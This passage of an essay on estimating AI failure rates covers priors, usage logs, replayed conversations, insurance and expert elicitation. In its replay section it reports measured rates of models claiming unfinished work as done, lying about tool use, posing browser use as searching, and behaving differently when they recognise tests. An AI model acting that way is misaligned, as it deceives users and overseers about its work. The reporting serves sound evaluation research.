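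weight = (h × N) / ((1 − h) × A)

For the shop's first test, the correct weight is (0.005 × 200)/(0.995 × 50), or about 1/50. A weight of 3 would be correct only if 43% of real messages were hostile, or 60% if the test had used 100 attacks instead of 50. No fixed weight can be correct for every test, because the correct weight depends on the share of real messages that are hostile and on the number of tests of each kind.

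Gooen may have meant the weight to reflect greater damage, but then it would count the same harm twice, as the domain factor can also do. A factor of 3 could also be far too low, because if the red team finds a trick that works every time and the shop doesn't fix it, one attacker could use it on 1,000 orders.

The shop can avoid the problem by keeping two priors, one for ordinary messages and one for attacks, and updating each with its own tests. It can then combine the two failure rates for several values of h, the share of messages that are hostile. If the rates are 1% for ordinary messages and 20% for attacks, the failure rate in use is 1.02% when 1 message in 1,000 is hostile, 1.2% when 1 in 100 is, and 2.9% when 1 in 10 is.

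## Logs of past use

A log records how a system performed for its real users, so the planner doesn't have to write realistic test questions or guess the share of hostile messages. Once someone has checked the logged outputs, the planner can update the default failure probability by adding the number of failures to one of the prior's two numbers and the number of successes to the other. How quickly the data outweigh the default depends as much on the prior's strength (the sum of its two numbers) as on its mean.

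Suppose the shop checks 1,000 of its support bot's replies and finds 5 wrong.

| Prior | Mean before | Mean after | 90% interval after | Chance that the rate is below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 10.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% to 1.0% | 94% |
| Beta(8, 80) | 9.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% to 1.8% | 30% |

Both priors began near 10%, but the estimate from Beta(8, 80) is now twice the estimate from Beta(1, 9). Beta(8, 80) is equivalent to starting with 8 failures, more than the shop found in its whole log. If the bot keeps getting 0.5% of replies wrong, the estimate falls to 0.6% after about 940 replies with Beta(1, 9), but only after about 7,500 with Beta(8, 80).

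For a bot with a 5% failure rate, 500 checks made the choice of prior nearly irrelevant. Rarer failures need longer logs, because the failures in the log have to outnumber those implied by the prior. The Delegation Risk Framework gives rough guidance that doesn't account for the failure rate. It suggests that 100 to 200 observations will significantly move a prior with a strength of 50, and that 500 or more will move one with a strength of 200. Beta(8, 80) has a strength of 88. After 200 replies with one failure, its mean would be 3.1%, still about six times the observed rate of 0.5%.

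One of Gooen's examples starts from a prior with a strength of 1,000 and a mean reliability of 90%. After 10 failures in 1,000 tasks, the mean reliability rises to 94.5%. The estimated failure rate therefore falls from 10% to 5.5%, which cuts the expected loss almost in half, although Gooen comments that the prior "barely moved".

### An error in the track-record rule

The same confusion between reliability and failure affects how the Delegation Risk Framework uses a log. Instead of putting the updated failure rate into the expected-loss formula, Gooen multiplies the original risk by a modifier:

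modifier = reliability before the log / reliability after the log

Expected loss is proportional to the failure rate, so the modifier should be the failure rate after accounting for the log divided by the rate before. The table compares the two rates for a component with a default reliability of 90%.

| Reliability after the log | Failure rate after the log | Gooen's modifier | Correct modifier |
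|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.92 | 0.2 |
| 85% | 15% | 1.06 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.29 | 3 |

In the first row, the failure rate has fallen by 95%, but Gooen's rule cuts the risk by only 10%. The rule can't cut it further, because even a component that never fails would get a modifier of 0.9. The estimate for a reliable component therefore stays close to the default, even when there is data that should replace it.

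For the shop's bot, the default of 0.1 gave an expected loss of $2,000 a month. After 5 failures in 1,000 replies, updating the Beta(1, 9) prior reduces the expected loss to about $120. Under Gooen's rule it is still about $1,810, so a shop using that rule with a budget of $500 would still reject the bot.

The rule is more dangerous when a component turns out worse than expected. Suppose a planner assumes that a piece of code fails 1% of the time, and the log shows that it fails 10% of the time. The expected loss is ten times the original estimate, but the rule raises the estimate by only 10%.

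The error also affects the Delegation Risk Framework's calculator. In the framework's example of 3 failures in 53 tasks, the estimated failure rate falls by 37%, but the calculator reduces the risk by only 4%. A planner can avoid the problem by ignoring the modifier and multiplying the updated failure rate by the damage.

Gooen's advice on old records can also cause a default to keep influencing the estimate indefinitely. The framework recommends halving the weight of a record every 30 to 90 days, which is sensible for a system that changes, but its formula never reduces the weight of the prior. With a half-life of 30 days and 1,000 replies a month, the log never counts for more than about 1,440 replies. If the bot gets 0.5% of replies wrong, the estimate based on Beta(8, 80) settles at about 1%, however long the bot runs. Gooen's other option, which counts only the last 100 tasks, would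 leave the estimate at about 4.5%. Discounting the prior at the same rate as the records would solve this.

### Reweighting a log when use changes

A log reflects the operational profile of the period it covers. If customers start asking different questions, the shop can calculate a failure rate for each kind of question and combine the rates using the new shares:

new failure rate = Σ new share of each kind × failure rate for that kind

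For the shop's log of 900 routine questions (1% wrong) and 100 exceptions (30% wrong), this gives the earlier figure of 15.5% for a month in which half of the questions are exceptions. This is the same as counting each logged exception five times and each routine question 0.56 times. The estimate depends mostly on the 100 exceptions, so it is less precise than one from 1,000 records of the new mix. Judged by the weights alone, the log is equivalent to about 360 such records.

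Reweighting assumes that each kind of question stays as hard as it was. It also can't help with a kind that is missing from the log, since there is no failure rate to reweight.

The Delegation Risk Framework proposes different weights, counting easy tasks as half an observation and very hard ones as two, on the grounds that hard tasks are more informative. If the shop gave routine questions a weight of 0.5 and exceptions a weight of 1.5, it would estimate an error rate of 8.3% for the original mix, but the bot actually got 3.9% wrong. The weights should depend on how often customers will ask each kind of question.

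The mix of questions matters more for some models than for others. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on two sets of reading questions. GPT-4o got 9.1% of the yes/no questions and 44.8% of the multiple-choice exam questions wrong, while Sonnet 4.5 got 10% and 16% wrong.

| Mix of questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% yes/no, 10% exam | 12.7% wrong | 10.6% wrong |
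| 10% yes/no, 90% exam | 41.2% wrong | 15.4% wrong |

A planner who expects the mix to change might reasonably prefer Sonnet 4.5 even if both models had the same failure rate in the log.

### Related tasks and several priors

Splitting a log by kind of question leaves some kinds with few records. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues address this with a method called HIP-LLM, which stands for Hierarchical Imprecise Probability for Large Language Models. It groups tasks into subdomains, such as programming in Python, and groups related subdomains into domains, such as coding. The calculation has four steps:

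1. Estimate the success rate for each subdomain, partly from its own results and partly from those of other subdomains in the same domain.
2. Combine the subdomains into a rate for each domain, using their shares of real use.
3. Combine the domains into an overall rate in the same way.
4. Repeat the calculation for every prior in a set, and report the lowest and highest results.

The borrowing in the first step is called partial pooling. In terms of failures, suppose the typical rate in a domain is μ, and ν is the number of observations that this typical rate counts for. If a subdomain has f failures in n trials, then:

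estimated failure rate = (μ × ν + f) / (ν + n)

Suppose refund questions typically have a failure rate of 4%, with a weight of 50 observations, and the bot has answered only four customers without receipts, one of them wrongly. The formula gives 5.6% instead of the observed 25%. With 100 wrong replies out of 400, it would give 22.7%, because the subdomain's 400 results would outweigh the 50 observations. Pooling prevents overreactions to a few records, but it can also hide a real problem. The shop could see the same 5.6% estimate even if the bot's true failure rate for customers without receipts were 30%.

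HIP-LLM treats μ and ν as uncertain and estimates them from the data. The set of priors in the fourth step is for planners who can't justify a single one. If the shop can't choose between Beta(1, 9) and Beta(8, 80), it can use both and report the range of estimated failure rates, whose width shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of prior. After 5 failures in 1,000 replies, the range is 0.6% to 1.2%. After 50 failures in 10,000, it narrows to 0.51% to 0.57%.

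Turning a belief into a set of priors is difficult. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor expects a success rate between 80% and 90%. The proposed intervals for the prior's parameters also allow an expected rate of 67%, so the set includes priors that the assessor would reject.

HIP-LLM can also estimate the chance that a model completes several tasks in a row without a failure. This chance depends on the width of the prior as well as its mean. Before any data is collected, the chance of ten correct replies is 47% under Beta(1, 9) and 40% under Beta(8, 80), even though Beta(1, 9) has the higher mean failure rate. Beta(1, 9) is wider, so it gives more weight to the possibility that the model almost never fails.

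An earlier method, HiBayES, also uses partial pooling. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, it starts from one prior meant to express no knowledge, produces a single distribution, and assumes the test data represent real use. HIP-LLM differs mainly in its set of priors and its explicit operational profile.

The experiments don't show that HIP-LLM is more accurate than the other methods. In one comparison, all the methods were given the correct operational profile for a simulation with a true success rate of 58.6% and between 100 and 1,000 trials per subdomain. HiBayES estimated 57.5%, HIP-LLM gave a range from 57.4% to 58.2%, and a simple beta calculation without pooling gave 57.8%. With ten times as much data, the methods again gave similar estimates, but two of HIP-LLM's ranges for the median lie outside its own 90% intervals, which must be a mistake.

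The tests of real models, which used two coding and two reading benchmarks, have a similar problem. The paper ranks GPT-4o second of four models overall and gives all four an expected success rate of about 80% to 87%. But combining GPT-4o's published scores with the paper's weights gives about 68%, the lowest of the four. The method is reasonable, but these numbers aren't reliable enough for a planner to copy.

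HIP-LLM assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier ones. This suits a bot that answers separate questions, but not an agent that keeps files and notes between tasks, since a mistake in one task can cause failures in later ones. To examine the effect of memory, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues asked a model 300 benchmark questions in one continuous session. They then raised the assumed success rate on that benchmark from 91.5% to as much as 94.5%, and the overall estimates rose smoothly. This shows how the estimates respond to a change in the average success rate, but not how they respond to failures that come in groups. The researchers accept that agents need a different kind of model, in which the chance of failure depends on the state left by earlier tasks.

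### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A log of one model's failures may not apply to its successor, but the users' messages can still serve as test questions. OpenAI began calling this approach "production evaluations" in December 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give it the fullest test in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted failures of 20 kinds in these replies and later checked the new model's replies to real users.

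The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although the model was already in use. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 and the previous model, GPT-5.2.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting as fact something its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
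| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about the use or results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases, far better than a default that might be wrong by a factor of 10. But the last row is off by a factor of 21, and in the wrong direction.

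A planner could also have predicted GPT-5.4's failure rates by assuming that they would match GPT-5.2's. Replaying conversations was more accurate than this method for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but did slightly worse on the average score that the researchers had chosen in advance. Without the first kind of failure in the table, replay would have done better on that score. Replay was more accurate for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by at least half, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Its advantage is in detecting large changes, which is useful because nobody knows beforehand which rates will change.

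Replay also predicted the direction of change much better than OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. For 13 large changes across three releases, replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times.

Replayed conversations also look less like tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of the ordinary evaluations. This reduces the problem of models behaving differently when they recognize a test.

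Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real product. Williams and colleagues checked this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced its observed rates. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Tools are especially hard to reproduce because websites and files change. For coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and examples of earlier tool results. When a model was then shown a real run and a simulated one and tried to pick the real one, it chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

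The conversations also need to resemble current use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 with newer models. The resulting predictions were wrong by a factor of about 3 on average. The errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of failure connected with agents as for the rest, probably because people rarely used chatbots as agents in those years.

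A shop that has never run a bot could test one on customers' old emails, for example by having it answer 500 of them and asking staff to check the replies. The emails would also give the shop a first estimate of its operational profile. Customers may write differently to a bot, and old emails can't show how they would react to its answers, but they are still likely to be more realistic than questions staff invent.

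The shop shouldn't use OpenAI's rates as its default, because they cover only the specific kinds of misbehavior in the table and leave out most honest mistakes, such as misreading the refund policy. OpenAI also doesn't expect its replay experiments to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages, so rare and severe failures still need targeted tests.

### What logs leave out

The most serious gap in a log is the errors that nobody noticed. Bäckström and colleagues could therefore calculate a crash rate for nuclear plant software from 44 million processor-hours, but had to use judgment to estimate how often it produced wrong outputs. Even the crash rate depends on the assumption that normal operation tests the software's error handling as thoroughly as an emergency would.

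A chatbot's log has the same weakness if it records only crashes and complaints. Customers complain when a bot wrongly refuses a refund, but few complain when it promises one they aren't entitled to, so a shop that counts only complaints will miss many of the errors that cost it money. To estimate the failure rate, staff need to check a random sample of all replies.

Signs of annoyance can help staff find failures, but they don't give a reliable count. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely as others to contain violations of its rules for models. If moods worsen in 10% of conversations, that group contains only about 18% of the conversations with violations. A shop that checked only annoyed customers would overestimate its failure rate and still miss most of the failures.

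Interventions can also hide what would have happened without them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a safety monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the log doesn't show whether braking was necessary, so engineers have to simulate the journey without the braking. Similarly, when the shop's bot passes a question to staff, the log contains the staff's answer but not the one the bot would have given. The shop would need the bot's answer to decide whether to let it handle more questions.

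Salako and Muhammad also show that logs without enough detail can lead even an analyst who tries to be conservative to make dangerously optimistic claims about reliability. Their example is a log that counts the monitor's failures without separating needless braking from missed dangers. The shop should also record what kind of mistake the bot made, because a single count of wrong replies would combine wrong opening hours with leaks of customer data.

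Model updates make older records less relevant. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 failure rates in OpenAI's study changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and lying about tools became about three times as common. As a compromise, the shop can give the old model's records less weight. If it counts each old reply as a tenth of an observation, 5 failures in 1,000 become 0.5 in 100, and Beta(1, 9) gives an estimate of 1.4% for the new model, instead of 0.6% at full weight. Choosing a tenth is a judgment, but the lower weight lets the new model's own results change the estimate quickly.

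Williams and colleagues found that the typical week-to-week variation in failure rates within one model's deployment was larger than the typical change between successive models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. A low failure rate in one week is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the year.

Users also change what they ask after a bad experience. Suppose customers learn that the bot handles questions about exceptions badly and start phoning the shop instead, so the bot receives 20 of these questions a month, down from 100. If it still answers 900 routine questions and fails at the same rate on each kind, its overall failure rate falls from 3.9% to 1.6%. The phone calls don't appear in the bot's log, but the shop can detect the change by tracking how many questions of each kind arrive through every channel.

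### Incident databases and insurance

A company without its own logs can't get a failure rate from public databases of AI incidents, because they record failures but not uses. If reported incidents grow by 50% in a year while use doubles, reported incidents per use fall by a quarter.

A 2026 study by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen examined four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits. The number of cases grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, depending on the database, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Eling warns that the growth partly reflects wider use of AI and changes in reporting and coverage, and that insurers shouldn't treat the figures as estimates of losses.

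Comparisons within a database can mislead for the same reason. In one of the four, physical harm was more than twice as common in incidents involving systems without human oversight as in those involving fully supervised ones, but this doesn't show that supervision halves the risk. Suppose 20% of incidents with unsupervised systems and 10% of those with supervised systems cause physical harm. If the supervised systems had three times as many incidents per use, perhaps because companies supervise the most dangerous applications, they would cause more physical harm per use.

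Insurers have to set prices despite this lack of data. Eling recommends narrow coverage, conservative limits on payouts, and prices based on scenarios instead of past claims. Insurers should also examine how a customer tests and supervises its models. An insurer using scenarios still has to choose probabilities, but a limit on payouts reduces its losses if it chooses badly.

For example, suppose an insurer estimates a 1% chance each year that the shop's bot will leak data and cause a loss of $500,000. Full coverage then has an expected cost of $5,000 a year. If the true chance is 5%, the expected cost is $25,000, which is $20,000 more than the insurer estimated. With a limit of $100,000 per claim, the same mistake adds only $4,000 a year to the insurer's expected cost. The limit makes a wrong estimate less costly for the insurer because the shop bears the rest of the loss, but it doesn't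 make the bot safer.

Eling considers operational errors with clear causes and limited losses to be insurable. Failures that affect many companies at once are much harder to insure, and language models make them more likely because so many companies rely on the same few models. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim each year. If their failures are independent, the insurer pays about $1 million in a typical year. If a fault in a shared model causes all of them, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 million about once a century. The average annual loss is the same in both cases, but an insurer that based its premiums on that average could go bankrupt in the second, and even several decades of claims records might not include such a loss.

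## Expert estimates and the case against a single number

A planner with no logs or test results can still ask people who know similar systems to estimate the failure probability. Their estimates can be as arbitrary as a default of 0.1, so their usefulness depends a lot on how the planner asks for them and combines them.

### From a guess to an estimate

The Delegation Risk Framework gives "What's the probability this AI will fail?" as an example of a bad question. Gooen suggests asking instead how many of 1,000 customer queries over the next 12 months will lead to a factually incorrect response that the customer acts on. Without that detail, one expert might count every factual error and another only the errors that cost money. In the earlier shop example, those rates were 10% and 0.5%.

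The planner should also ask for percentiles. An expert thinks the true rate has a 5% chance of being below their 5th percentile and a 5% chance of being above their 95th. The range between the two is usually too narrow. According to Gooen, experts' 90% intervals contain the true value only 50 to 70% of the time, so the framework suggests making them one and a half times as wide.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first answers alone, so that nobody's first number influences the others. The group then discusses the answers, each expert revises alone, and the analyst combines the results without requiring the experts to agree. For each quantity, the experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true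 value lies in that range.

The rule for combining the experts' answers can change the result considerably. Gooen recommends the geometric mean for probabilities. Suppose three experts put the failure rate of the shop's support bot at 1%, 4% and 10%. The geometric mean is 3.4%, and the ordinary average is 5%. If the planner asks for success rates instead, the same experts will say 99%, 96% and 90%. The geometric mean then implies a failure rate of 5.1%, while the ordinary average still implies 5%.

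Converting an expert's answer into a prior can also distort it. In one of Gooen's examples, an expert thinks an event is 70 to 90% likely, probably about 80%, and the framework converts this to roughly Beta(6, 2). That distribution has a mean of 75% and a 90% interval from 48% to 95%, which is much wider than the expert's range. If the expert meant 70 to 90% as a 90% interval, the prior should be worth about 40 observations instead of 8.

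### Weighting experts by their accuracy

The simplest way to combine experts' estimates is to give each expert the same weight. Roger Cooke's Classical Model instead weights experts by how well they answer calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't.

Suppose the shop wants to let its bot issue refunds without approval. It asks an engineer, a support manager and a lawyer to estimate the share of refund requests for which the bot would issue a refund that the written policy forbids. It also asks them to estimate the failure rates of ten older bots whose replies people have already checked.

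If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the expert's 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. Cooke's method measures the departure from this pattern with:

D = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

Here N is the number of calibration questions, s is the observed share of answers in each range, and p is the expected share. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large. The analyst calculates it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

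| Expert | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the new bot | True answers in each range, lowest to highest | Statistical accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.5%, 1%, 1.9% | 0, 3, 3, 4 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Support manager | 0.9%, 4%, 11% | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 85% |
| Lawyer | 3.3%, 10%, 22% | 2, 6, 2, 0 | 0.12 | 15% |

The engineer was overconfident, since four of the ten true rates were above the engineer's 95th percentile. The method gives no weight to experts who score below a cutoff, here 0.05. It multiplies the other experts' scores by a measure of how narrow their intervals are, so nobody can earn a high weight by always answering "between 0 and 100%". The weights in the table assume that the manager's and lawyer's intervals were equally narrow on the calibration questions.

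After fitting a beta distribution to each expert's percentiles, the planner gets an average failure rate of 5.7% with either set of weights, because the engineer's low estimate and the lawyer's high one happen to offset each other. But the chance that the rate is below 1% is 18% with equal weights and only 5% with Cooke's. That difference matters if the shop can tolerate a rate of 1% but not 5%.

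With only ten calibration questions, a single one can change the result substantially. If one more true rate had been above the manager's 95th percentile instead of just below it, the manager's accuracy would have fallen from 0.68 to 0.24 and the weight from 85% to 66%.

There is good evidence that experts need checking. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications of the Classical Model were statistically accurate. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* found that Cooke's weights outperformed equal weights on the calibration questions in all but one of the 33 studies. However, this comparison favored Cooke's method because the same questions had been used to set the weights.

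A fairer test uses some of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to judge the result. Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* explains that researchers rely on such splits because engineering studies don't have thousands of experts and years of data for each panel. Even this test covers only questions with known answers, so a shop still has to assume that someone who judges old bots well will judge a new one well.

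### Expert estimates of AI risk

The most detailed published expert estimates for AI concern cyberattacks. They estimate how much a language model would help a criminal, not how often it gives a wrong answer, but the experts face a similar problem in converting benchmark results into a probability in real use.

Murray and colleagues split an attack into steps and ask experts about each one. A typical question is how likely a crime group would be to develop a certain type of malware if a particular benchmark task were the hardest its model could solve more than 90% of the time. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the analyst interpolates between their answers. When a new model comes out, the analyst can convert its benchmark score into a probability without asking the experts again.

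An earlier pilot shows how far experts can disagree under this method. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) told two groups of security experts that criminals without a language model succeed at creating malware 25% of the time. The experts then estimated the success rate for criminals using models that could solve harder and harder tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The table gives their estimates after discussion.

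| Time the fastest human team needed for the task | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

The experts' average estimate for the hardest task is 58%, but every expert's own answer was more than 11 percentage points away from that. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than isolated puzzles. More Cybench results wouldn't settle this, because the groups disagree about what success on Cybench means.

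Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together. On the second-hardest task, Group A's estimates ran from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% afterward. A planner who consulted only Group A would have seen close agreement and might have mistaken it for accuracy. Only seven experts answered, and the researchers excluded two from the analysis for misreading the question.

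A later study took much more of the experts' time. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for a single type of ransomware attack. The analysts weighted all nine experts equally.

They also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average, as people should if they take disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied by expert from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert's estimate was three times lower than the figure for criminals without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure.

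### Language models as stand-in experts

Since human experts are scarce and slow, Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five fictional security experts. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and always within 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower than the human ones. Expected loss is probability multiplied by damage, so if the damage estimate is 70% too low, the expected loss will be too, even when the probability is right.

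The five fictional experts agreed with each other more than the humans did, but all five were the same model, so their agreement adds little evidence. They also sometimes estimated a smaller effect when the attacker's model was more capable, contrary to their instructions. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports that in other work, models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and had a positive bias.

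People reviewing someone else's numbers can also be too easily influenced by them. Murray and colleagues gave one security expert 12 probabilities to review, falsified three of them, and warned that some might be false. The expert objected to all three, but called one that had been raised from 50% to 85% "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. A reviewer who sees a default of 0.1 may likewise suggest 0.07, even if they would have estimated 0.02 on their own.

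Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe further problems that 22 experts raised at a workshop:

- Few people know both AI and the field where it might do harm, and good general forecasters may not be able to replace them on technical questions.
- Estimates from a language model are partly circular, because the model belongs to the class of systems whose risk the planner wants to measure.
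- Most risk models assume that their inputs are independent. Five inputs have 10 pairs that could be related, and ten inputs have 45.
- The catastrophes in question haven't happened, so nobody can compare the estimates with outcomes.

The last problem is much smaller for a support bot, because the shop can compare its experts' estimates of ordinary errors with a few hundred checked replies. It can't do this for a rare leak of customer data, so in that case it is closer to the position of the workshop's participants.

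### Beliefs about AI accuracy

Even a careful procedure starts from what people already believe about AI. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 240 people and 7,200 trials to test how such beliefs change. Participants used what appeared to be one AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers had scripted its answers to have a fixed accuracy on each task.

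People carried their beliefs from one task to the next. If someone's estimate of the system's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. If the evidence should lower someone's estimate of a failure rate from 10% to 4%, they would lower it only to about 7%.

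The same could happen to an expert who has just watched a model write excellent code and then has to estimate how well it applies a refund policy. In the malware pilot, where tasks came in order of difficulty, some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about AI started with higher estimates of its accuracy, so a panel of AI specialists might also start out more optimistic than other people.

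Some carry-over is reasonable because a real model that does well at one task is often good at others, although Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to reset their beliefs for each task. Slow updating is also correct for someone with a strong, well-founded prior. Both effects may be smaller in specialists, who have more time, can look up measured failure rates, and must give reasons.

To keep experts from updating only half as much as they should, planners can ask them just for a prior before the test, then add the test's failures and successes themselves with the beta formula. Planners can also ask about refunds before showing experts the model's results on other tasks, to limit how much those results influence the refund estimates.

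### Reasons to give no number

Some researchers object to asking for a single probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that one number mixes up randomness and ignorance. In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the Plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6. If you extrapolate from the sides you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

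Lohn represents an expert's opinion as three numbers that sum to 1: certainty that an event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and probability is C / (C + N). An expert with C = 0.25 and N = 0.75 gives the event a 25% probability and claims to know everything relevant. An expert with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003 also gives it 25% but admits to knowing almost nothing. A decision maker should treat these two experts very differently, but can't tell them apart from the probability alone.

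The method also has difficulties when experts disagree. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they instead assign it to there being no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange results, and that experts may be no better at estimating Belief than probability.

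Lohn's argument is weakest for common failures because it concerns events with no history. Lohn accepts that probability often works well where people can collect statistics, as with ordinary computer intrusions, and a shop can collect statistics on a model's wrong replies within days. A wide prior, or a range of results from several priors, can also express ignorance, although Lohn objects that any distribution imposes a shape that the evidence rarely justifies.

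Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, doubt that planners can list everything that might go wrong with a language model, let alone assign probabilities. They adapt a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from other fields, and most of these strategies need no probabilities. The strategies fall into five groups: sturdier designs, detection and response, systematic searches for hazards, defenses against opponents who adapt, and planning in stages. Planners choose among them based on how much harm a failure could do, what resources they have, and whether anyone might attack the system.

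In an earlier project to reduce invented answers from a language model, reviewers judged 15% of these strategies to be both new to the project and highly promising. This rating supports the catalogue as a source of ideas, but it doesn't show how much the strategies reduced errors. Gutfraind and Bier warn that overlapping safeguards add cost and can create new ways to fail. They also expect planners to use more probabilities as data accumulate, so their case against numbers is mainly about new systems.

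Civil aviation has long avoided assigning failure probabilities to software. Under DO-178C, the industry's software standard, developers give a program one of five levels based on the worst effect its failure could have, and higher levels require more checks during development. Developers therefore don't have to run the million-year tests that Butler and Finelli showed are needed to confirm a tiny failure rate.

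Aviation still sets numerical limits on failures of the aircraft's systems. Murray and colleagues cite a US rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Aviation's approach to software also depends on engineers being able to trace code back to written requirements, which nobody can do for the billions of parameters in a language model. The approach is better suited to the ordinary code around the model, such as a program that blocks refunds above a limit.

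### The reply from quantitative analysts

Paté-Cornell argues that describing risks only in words makes it impossible to compare them rationally, and tends to hide the possibility that several things will fail together. Probabilities can be estimated even without statistics, because a Bayesian probability can rest on expert judgment and can cover both randomness and ignorance. But Paté-Cornell is cautious about experts, and thinks they are most useful on the parts of a problem where they have experience. The shop's lawyer, for example, may know which refunds the policy forbids but not how often a model misreads it.

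Numerical estimates are also easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If an expert says that a bot will "significantly" increase wrong refunds, almost any result will fit. If the expert says 4%, with a 95th percentile of 11%, then 30 wrong refunds in the first 100 requests would show that the estimate was too low.

Another common reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Someone who accepts a risk is acting as if its probability were low enough for the benefit to justify the risk, and stating that probability lets other people challenge it.

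### Letting a model issue refunds

Suppose the shop gets 100 refund requests a month and pays staff $4 to decide each one. Eighty are for $100 or less, and a wrong refund on one of these costs $40 on average. The other 20 are larger, and a wrong refund costs $400. If staff make no mistakes and the bot fails equally often on both kinds, using the bot saves money on small requests when its failure rate is below 10% (4/40), and on large ones when the rate is below 1% (4/400).

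| Bot's failure rate | Monthly result if it decides small requests only | Monthly result if it decides all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | saves $304 | saves $344 |
| 5.7% | saves $138 | loses $238 |
| 15% | loses $160 | loses $1,280 |

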